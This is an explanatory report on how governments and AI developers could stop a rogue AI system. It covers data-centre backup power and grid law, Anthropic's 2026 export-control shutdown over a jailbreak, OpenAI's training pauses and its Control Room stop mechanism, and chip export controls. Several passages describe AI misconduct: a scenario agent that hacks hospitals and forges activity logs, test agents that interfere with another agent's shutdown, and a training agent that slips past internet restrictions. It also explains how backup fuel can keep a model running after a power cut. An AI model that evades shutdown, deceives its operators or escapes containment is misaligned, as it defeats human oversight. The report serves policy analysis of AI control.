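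### How a data centre keeps running

A data centre's backup equipment is designed to keep it running when the grid fails. Batteries take over almost instantly. In one common design, a bank of batteries protects 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, while in another, much smaller batteries sit in the racks and protect 3 or 4 kilowatts each. The batteries hold little energy, but enough to last until diesel generators start. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while the diesel engine starts.

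The Virginia disturbances were brief, and the data centres themselves switched to backup power. A substation fire in Loudoun County in summer 2025 was closer to what would happen if a utility cut the supply. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environmental regulator, that the data centres that depended on the substation ran on backup power for several days.

Backup power lasts as long as the fuel does. A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a site drawing 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, would use:

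100,000 kilowatts × 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour = 27,000 litres an hour

That is 648,000 litres a day. If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, the site needs about 22 deliveries a day. Officials who had cut the grid supply could therefore also stop the tankers and wait for the site to use up its stored fuel, whether that took one day or three.

But that assumes the site keeps using 100 megawatts. One copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips, which would fit in a single modern rack. If the rack and its cooling drew 150 kilowatts and the operator turned everything else off, the generators would burn about 40 litres an hour, and the 648,000 litres would last about 22 months. Large generators waste fuel when they produce so little power, but even at three times that rate the fuel would last seven months. Cutting off power and fuel could therefore stop a large training run within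 days, since training needs most of the site, but could take many months to stop a finished model.

Sites without backup power for their AI chips, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, would stop as soon as their power was cut. Other companies may also leave out backup power at training sites, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy.

### Sites with their own power plants

Cutting the grid connection may achieve even less at a data centre with its own power plant, such as Colossus 2, which has turbines in Mississippi. More data centres will probably have their own plants. McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* cites an estimate by researchers at Urgewald, an environmental group, that about 37 per cent of the gas-fired capacity proposed in the past two years is linked to data centres and AI. Some of those plants will supply the wider grid, so the figure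 overstates how many data centres will have their own.

A gas plant is easier to cut off from its fuel than diesel generators are, because it usually receives gas through a pipeline and stores little on site. The pipeline company could stop the turbines fairly quickly by closing a valve. However, any diesel generators would still start, and closing the valve might also cut off other customers. Officials would need to give orders to both a pipeline company and an electric utility, possibly in two states.

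On-site power also endangers the people who carry out a shutdown. In July 2026, one Virginia data centre fed current back into the broken line during three of the attempts to restore it. A crew therefore cannot assume a line is safe to touch just because the utility has disconnected its end.

### Rules that already let grid operators disconnect data centres

Texas passed the best-known law of this kind, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. According to Utility Dive, it requires large users connected to the transmission grid to accept power cuts during "firm load shed", when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has so little power left that it must also cut off ordinary customers to prevent a wider collapse.

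The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* requires each utility to have a procedure for this and to make sure any necessary equipment is in place before a customer connects. The requirement covers connections made after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

ERCOT can also act earlier in an emergency, once it has used nearly all its other reserves. It may then have utilities tell large customers to reduce their demand or run their backup generators, but it must give notice. According to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary of the law, this applies to sites whose generators can meet at least half their demand but cannot send power to the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* leaves emissions limits in force, which may restrict how long a site can run on diesel.

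PJM has no permanent authority like this, so in 2026 it asked the federal government for temporary authority. The first emergency order, for 26 to 31 January, allowed it to make data centres use their backup generators as a last resort, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

PJM applied again on 17 May because hot weather had coincided with maintenance at power stations, and it expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve. PJM (2026) asked for utilities to be able to disconnect data centres from the grid so that the centres would automatically switch to their own generators. The next day, the Department of Energy issued an order that lasted until 20 May.

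PJM made another request on 27 June, ahead of a heat wave, and the Energy Secretary signed an order three days later. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reports that the request covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. PJM also wants a more lasting arrangement, and in a May white paper it proposed cutting power to new customers when demand is high, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Nation’s Largest Grid Operator Warns Drastic Measures Required*.

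| Rule | Which sites | What they must do | Notice and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, firm load shed | New large users on the transmission grid, with some exemptions | Accept a cut, using equipment installed before connection | When ERCOT is already cutting off other customers |
| Texas, backup power | Large users whose generators can meet at least half their demand | Run the generators or reduce demand | With notice, after ERCOT has used nearly all other reserves |
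| Texas, paid service | Volunteers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more | Reduce demand or switch to generators | At least 24 hours' notice |
| Federal orders for PJM, 2026 | Data centres and other large users with backup power | Run the backup power | Shortly before or during the most serious stage of a power shortage |

These rules show that cutting a data centre's grid supply is technically and legally possible. But their purpose is to relieve the grid, which a data centre does even if it keeps running on diesel. PJM based its May request on the expectation that disconnected sites would keep running. If the purpose were to stop an AI system, a switch to diesel would defeat it.

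A day's notice helps a company move its work elsewhere before a power shortage, but it would give a rogue system, or a developer that did not want to stop, the same opportunity. Cuts for a shortage end when demand falls, usually within hours or days, while a dangerous model might have to stay off indefinitely. Grid operators also choose sites by size and location and have no reason to know which models run there. A government could still build on the Texas equipment, but it would need a separate legal power to order a cut and a requirement that the site's batteries and generators stop at the same time.

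### Why a power cut is the last resort

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published at Brown University in October, examines what would happen if American officials tried to stop an AI system by cutting its power. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. It ranks the possible responses in six steps, with cutting grid power last because it is the most expensive and least precise.

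| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting and monitoring the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnecting it from networks and cancelling its passwords and keys | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
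| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Forcing others to cut the network links | Internet carriers, exchanges and hosting sites | Officials miss one of the links, or have no suitable legal power |
| 6 | Cutting the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

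The paper's example is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It does not use a threat to civilisation because officials might ignore legal obstacles in such a case. In the example, a medium-sized company licenses a frontier model for cyber operations, trains it further and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The original developer has no control over the new agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates more accounts for itself and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent gives it false activity logs.

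This scenario is plausible, but the most obvious response is on the fourth rung. The building's owner could switch off the cabinets that the company rents, which would stop those machines without cutting power to anyone else. A grid cut would matter only if the owner refused or was unable to act, and even then the building's generators might keep the machines running. The paper similarly calls grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop" and describes a court order as the realistic route if private companies do not act.

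Colgan and colleagues warn that several rungs could fail together. A capable system might deceive the staff who would normally stop it, tamper with the computers that carry the order, or create enough doubt that nobody could agree there was an emergency. A little experimental evidence supports part of this. In tests described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, AI agents interfered with the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 per cent of runs involving several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent in control experiments. These tests took place in controlled environments, so they do not show how often this would happen in a real emergency.

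The paper identifies five ways a power-cut order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the few machines needed to run a finished model, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act. It also acknowledges that a power cut is unlikely to work if the system can move to other computers before officials find it and issue an order.

### What American law allows

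The most obvious federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the Energy Secretary used for the PJM orders. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that it authorises temporary connections of power plants and transmission facilities during a war or an emergency. The article also discusses a controversial 2025 order that kept Michigan's Campbell coal plant available even though regulators had already decided that the grid did not need it.

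The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) based the May emergency on a sudden increase in demand, shortages of electricity and generating equipment, and "other causes". A government lawyer might argue that "other causes" includes a rogue AI system, particularly if the system was attacking power companies. But the section was written to keep electricity flowing, and a court could easily decide that it does not allow officials to cut off a customer's power for a reason unrelated to the grid. Using the section to order the data centre to stop its own generators would be even harder.

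Another part of the same Act, added in 2015, lets the Energy Secretary order emergency measures for up to 15 days if the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic attack on the grid. This power might apply to an AI agent that was breaking into utilities, though lawyers could argue about whether a machine acting without human instructions can be malicious. It would not obviously apply to an agent that was only stealing money or copying itself.

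Officials would face similar problems in cutting a data centre's network links. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Nobody has established how this would work for a data centre with several internet connections, each belonging to a different company. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for doing so as ill-suited, untested or both.

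A utility could in theory cut the supply without a government order. But utilities generally have to serve paying customers, and usually need a reason such as an electrical hazard to disconnect one without warning. A utility manager who received an urgent call about a rogue AI system would have to consider whether the call was genuine, and whether the utility might have to pay for the damage if it was not.

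The government has a clearer route through the courts, where a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if immediate and irreparable harm is likely. A judge might grant the order within hours, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. The government would still need a valid legal claim, evidence, and the name of somebody to receive the order. In the Brown scenario, the agent's false logs would make the evidence hard to collect, though the hospitals and utilities could supply some.

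Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper that Financial Express describes, suggests that the legal problem is widespread. Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80 per cent had no usable means of stopping the system. In about four-fifths of those cases, the missing element was legal authority, not technology. Most of these cases probably did not involve rogue AI, so the figures are weak evidence of how often anyone would need to cut a data centre's power. They do support the Brown paper's view that engineering alone will not be enough.

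Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That is largely true of the AI Kill Switch Act, but less so of the British amendments, which the paper does not cover.

The speed of the PJM orders suggests that the federal government can act within a day or so when its legal power is clear and the companies know what to do. To stop a rogue AI system, it would be more useful to send such an order to the data centre's operator than to the utility. Many American computer rooms have an emergency power-off control for firefighters, which disconnects the equipment from the batteries and generators as well as the grid. Owners often leave it out where the electrical code allows, because people have pressed it by mistake.

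## Shutdowns and pauses that have already happened

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an urgent order to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that night Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone. OpenAI paused some of its own work later that summer and again in September. Both companies used their own controls, and no one cut power or disabled chips.

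### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable went on general release with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A way past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

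On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic left both models running.

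Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic had not yielded to persuasion or a telephoned deadline, but it complied within five hours of receiving a written order that carried penalties, even though it thought the government was mistaken. It had strong reasons to obey because it is an American company within easy reach of American courts and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A foreign operator or a criminal group might have ignored the same order.

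The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card may suggest where customers are, but it doesn't show their citizenship. Anthropic could not verify every user's citizenship in one evening, so it closed both models to all users and left its older models available.

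A government can therefore cut off one group of users only if the developer already knows who belongs to it. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would avoid this problem if it named a particular account, but not if it described a kind of person.

### Why using a model might count as an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country, but they can also apply to information shared within it. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled designs to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, which generally means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

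The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

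Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation meant to keep American products away from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the government's stated fear but is an odd basis for cutting off a user in Canada.

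It was also unclear what Anthropic would be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, since anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.

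The models' answers are a harder case. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a controlled hacking tool. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models and did not mention any particular kind of answer.

Access is the broadest of the three and has the weakest legal support. A customer who types a question never sees the weights or the source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked that power.

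The government's best reply may be that distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities to people who never touch its weights. Harvard Law Review doubts that this makes access to a model count as a release. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it seems a better reason to limit how many each customer can ask than to ban all foreign users.

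Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later. Anthropic had obeyed and negotiated, so the order achieved its purpose whether or not it was lawful. If the government's legal theory is right, it could apply to many other online services. Mayer Brown warns that the department could extend its control to a wide range of activity involving foreigners. That might include renting AI chips.

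### The government's reasons and the missing standard

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. The administration, he said, asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and pausing access.

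Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The jailbreak was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could do the same.

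Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift the restrictions. If they were right about the jailbreak, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. Officials might still have reasoned that one gap in the safeguards could lead to others, and only those safeguards kept Fable's users from using Mythos's abilities.

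Rozenshtein's main criticism, which resembles Dean Ball's, is that the order had no governing standard, a problem whichever side was right. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. War on the Rocks, which covers national security, published a similar argument that a structured process and a proportionate remedy are necessary even when the evidence is sound.

One official described a rough standard to Axios, saying that no other model was as capable as Mythos and that any model that reached its level would have to go through the administration. That is a reason for treating Anthropic differently, but without a published measure of that level, another developer could not tell whether its next model would qualify. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about Fable's release several times beforehand and heard no objection, so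 consulting officials in advance had not made its position any safer.

The lack of a standard also made it hard to dismiss suspicions about the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order when it came. The government may still have had good technical reasons, but published criteria would have made it much easier to show that it would have treated any other company the same way.

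Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. It has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were sound. Because the companies would be writing the standard for their own products, a regulator would need to check both the criteria and the scores.

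### How Anthropic restored access

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable remained closed.

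Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, more than 18 days after users had lost it.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters account carried by DW. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The two sides settled these terms in private letters. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) complains that they published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied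 the government. A future developer in the same position would have to negotiate from the beginning.

The order also cut off people using the models to protect computer systems. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that it hurt these defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The law professor Théodore Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. It applied to every foreign country, and in practice Americans lost access too. But a European company deciding whether to depend on an American model may care more about how quickly access ended than about the motive.

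Anthropic did not say in its statements how much money it lost. The harm was probably smaller than one might expect from the number of users, because Fable had been available for only three days and customers could go back to an older model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be a harder test.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI began restricting its own research immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July. It stopped frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the jobs one by one as it made them safer.

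OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the breach and because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards, and many other Astra jobs had to wait until they met the new security requirements.

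The company described the cost and delay to its research as great but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. If running them for a project cost $100 million, monitoring would add about $20 million. The pause lasted two weeks, but the monitoring expense is continuing.

After OpenAI's monitoring system finds worrying activity, it may take up to 30 minutes to alert staff. If the activity is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The rule sensibly doesn't require them to prove that the model is dangerous before they stop it. But neither limit applies until the system detects something. Part of the monitoring reads the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)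 points out that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to what a model is trying to do.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run triggered an alert. It was supposed to have no live internet access, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

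The delay was five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced a month earlier for its most serious alerts. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some previous ones, and the agent seems to have done little harm. Still, the delay is more informative than the written rule because it shows what happened when an automatic control failed and people had to decide. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the agent interfered with the stop.

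OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that almost every remaining service with an outside connection had a weakness. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

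The September pause stopped one agent and gave OpenAI time to find flaws that a later agent might have used. It also shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a short delay without a government order. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have accepted a six-month delay while its competitors continued.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced a central stop mechanism for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

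1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for a unique identification number. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request and the model produces nothing more for that job.

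The delay occurs because the software briefly stores the results of its permission checks instead of querying Control Room for each of a very large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

Control Room resembles the short-lived online permits that engineers have proposed for chips, except that OpenAI issues the permission itself and enforces it in software. It has a similar weakness, because every research job loses access to its model if Control Room fails. That is acceptable in a laboratory, where researchers can usually restart the work later. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI says its public services already have a separate, more centralised way to take a model down.

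Stopping the model's output may also leave the rest of the research job running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, so a program that an agent had already started might continue. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has used it.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Government's telephone call to Anthropic | Users lose Fable 5 | About 9 hours |
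| Written order to Anthropic | Users lose Fable 5 | Less than 5 hours |
| OpenAI reviewer acknowledges the September alert | Staff stop the run by hand | About 2.5 hours |
| Most serious kind of alert reaches OpenAI's staff | Staff must pause the activity unless the alarm is false | 30 minutes |
| Control Room receives an order to stop | The model produces no more output for the job | At most 35 seconds |

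If OpenAI's monitoring and its staff each took their full 30 minutes, Control Room's 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the time between discovering a problem and stopping the job, so eliminating them would barely change the total. Letting the monitoring system stop a job by itself would save far more time but cause more false alarms. That seems worthwhile for research jobs, since a mistaken stop mostly wastes computing.

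OpenAI has also tried to make emergency stops less necessary. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI decides whether its own models pass, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

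Neither company refused a binding order, and none of these accounts describes a model that tried to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic objected but removed the models itself, and OpenAI chose when to pause and resume. The speeds in the table therefore apply to operators who cooperate and whose controls work. If a government ordered OpenAI to stop a training run, it would need OpenAI's staff to give the instruction to Control Room, and a way to check that they had.

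## The enforcement record of chip export controls

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped their models quickly because their own staff did it. US export controls on AI chips have to work against buyers who would rather not comply, many of them beyond the reach of American courts. The controls are also the only large licensing system for computing power in operation. Their record since 2022 includes frequent rule changes, chips redesigned to avoid the limits, and a great deal of smuggling.

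### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export control system. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it is exporting, where the item is going, who will use it and for what.

Suppose a company wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai. It starts with a list of controlled items, which grades AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains the measure, which amounts to:

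TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

The H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The strictest controls start at 4,800. The rules cover foreign chips made with American technology, so they apply to the H200 even though it is made in Taiwan. They still apply after the chip goes into a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

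China is one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, so this sale needs a licence. A sale to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia would also need one, because since 2023 the rules have depended partly on where a buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

The exporter also checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names organisations that the government considers a security risk. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the list. It suspended the change about six weeks later, following trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). BIS has since extended the suspension. Some uses, such as work for a foreign military intelligence service, can require a licence even if the buyer is acceptable. For certain other sales, an exception lets the exporter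 ship without applying for a licence if it meets published conditions.

US officials used to presume that they would refuse applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China. Since January 2026 they have considered these applications case by case, but only if an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule also limits shipments of a product to China to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorised ones cannot use the chips remotely.

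Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exporting without a licence can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation, as well as the loss of export privileges. A large server maker could easily afford the fine, but losing the right to export might ruin it.

### Computers and chips that overtook the limits

The United States had already tried to control computing power in the 1990s, when it limited exports of supercomputers based on their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China or Russia. Ordinary business computers soon approached that speed, so President Clinton raised the limit several times, and President Bush raised it to 190,000 in January 2002. The limit had increased 27-fold in six years, doubling about every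 15 months.

Buyers could also link enough machines below the threshold to do the work of a controlled one. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly for this reason.

The modern chip controls began on 7 October 2022, with limits on a chip's computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing performance of its best chips but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by replacing the link-speed test with one for performance density, which compares a chip's computing performance with its size. The rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger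 Yard* (2023).

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's computing speed but plenty of fast memory, so it is better for running models than for training them. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department required a licence in April 2025. The department relented in July, but China then restricted the imports itself.

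The redesigned chips were legal, and they show that a manufacturer will build up to any published limit. But the limits still made computing power more expensive for the buyers. At these figures, Chinese customers paid about $82,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about $33,000 for the whole of Colossus 2, including its buildings and power equipment. The comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because it measures raw speed and ignores memory.

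### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

By 2024, officials were also worried about chips being rerouted through other countries. That autumn, BIS created a programme for validated data centres. A foreign site that passed one security review could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Companies in 18 allied countries could generally use an exception. Embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal. Most other countries each had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

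The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule split the data-centre programme in two. Companies from the United States and certain partner countries could apply for a single approval to build in most of the world, if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. Companies from elsewhere could get approval for particular places, up to a set size, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

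The AI Diffusion Rule was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the older controls on China stayed in place. The administration took 18 months to issue a replacement.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences. Quartz (2026) attributes this gap to the May announcement, though a BIS spokesperson insisted that the licence requirement had existed since 2023. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement applied to Chinese companies wherever they were. If exporters genuinely misunderstood the rule for a year, poor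 drafting was partly to blame. A licensing authority that withdraws a broad rule should probably state on the same day which duties remain.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, planning to build models in data centres there and take the models home. The Commerce Department's earlier advice on remote use seemed to allow such rentals.

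A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in Macau or one of the 22 embargoed countries, or whose ultimate parent is. Being aware of a high probability that this is the case counts as knowing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers indirect customers, such as a firm that rents the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

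| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access, 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 |
| Small orders for one customer in a year, diffusion rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default allocation for one country, diffusion rule | 790 million | 50,000 |

The limit is much easier to reach with Nvidia's newest chips, because four racks of its GB300 system exceed it. Still, 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need just over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. A customer just below the limit could therefore build a fairly capable model slowly, but not a frontier one.

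A company might try to rent a few hundred chips from each of several data centres, but BIS counts linked sites together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites can be linked digitally if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. Several sites working on one training run would almost certainly count as linked. It is less clear whether sites running separate copies of a finished model, each answering its own users, would count.

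A chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and must be able to give this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives sellers a strong reason to avoid secretive customers. But the seller relies on the data centre's own records, and an operator willing to smuggle chips could also list fake customers.

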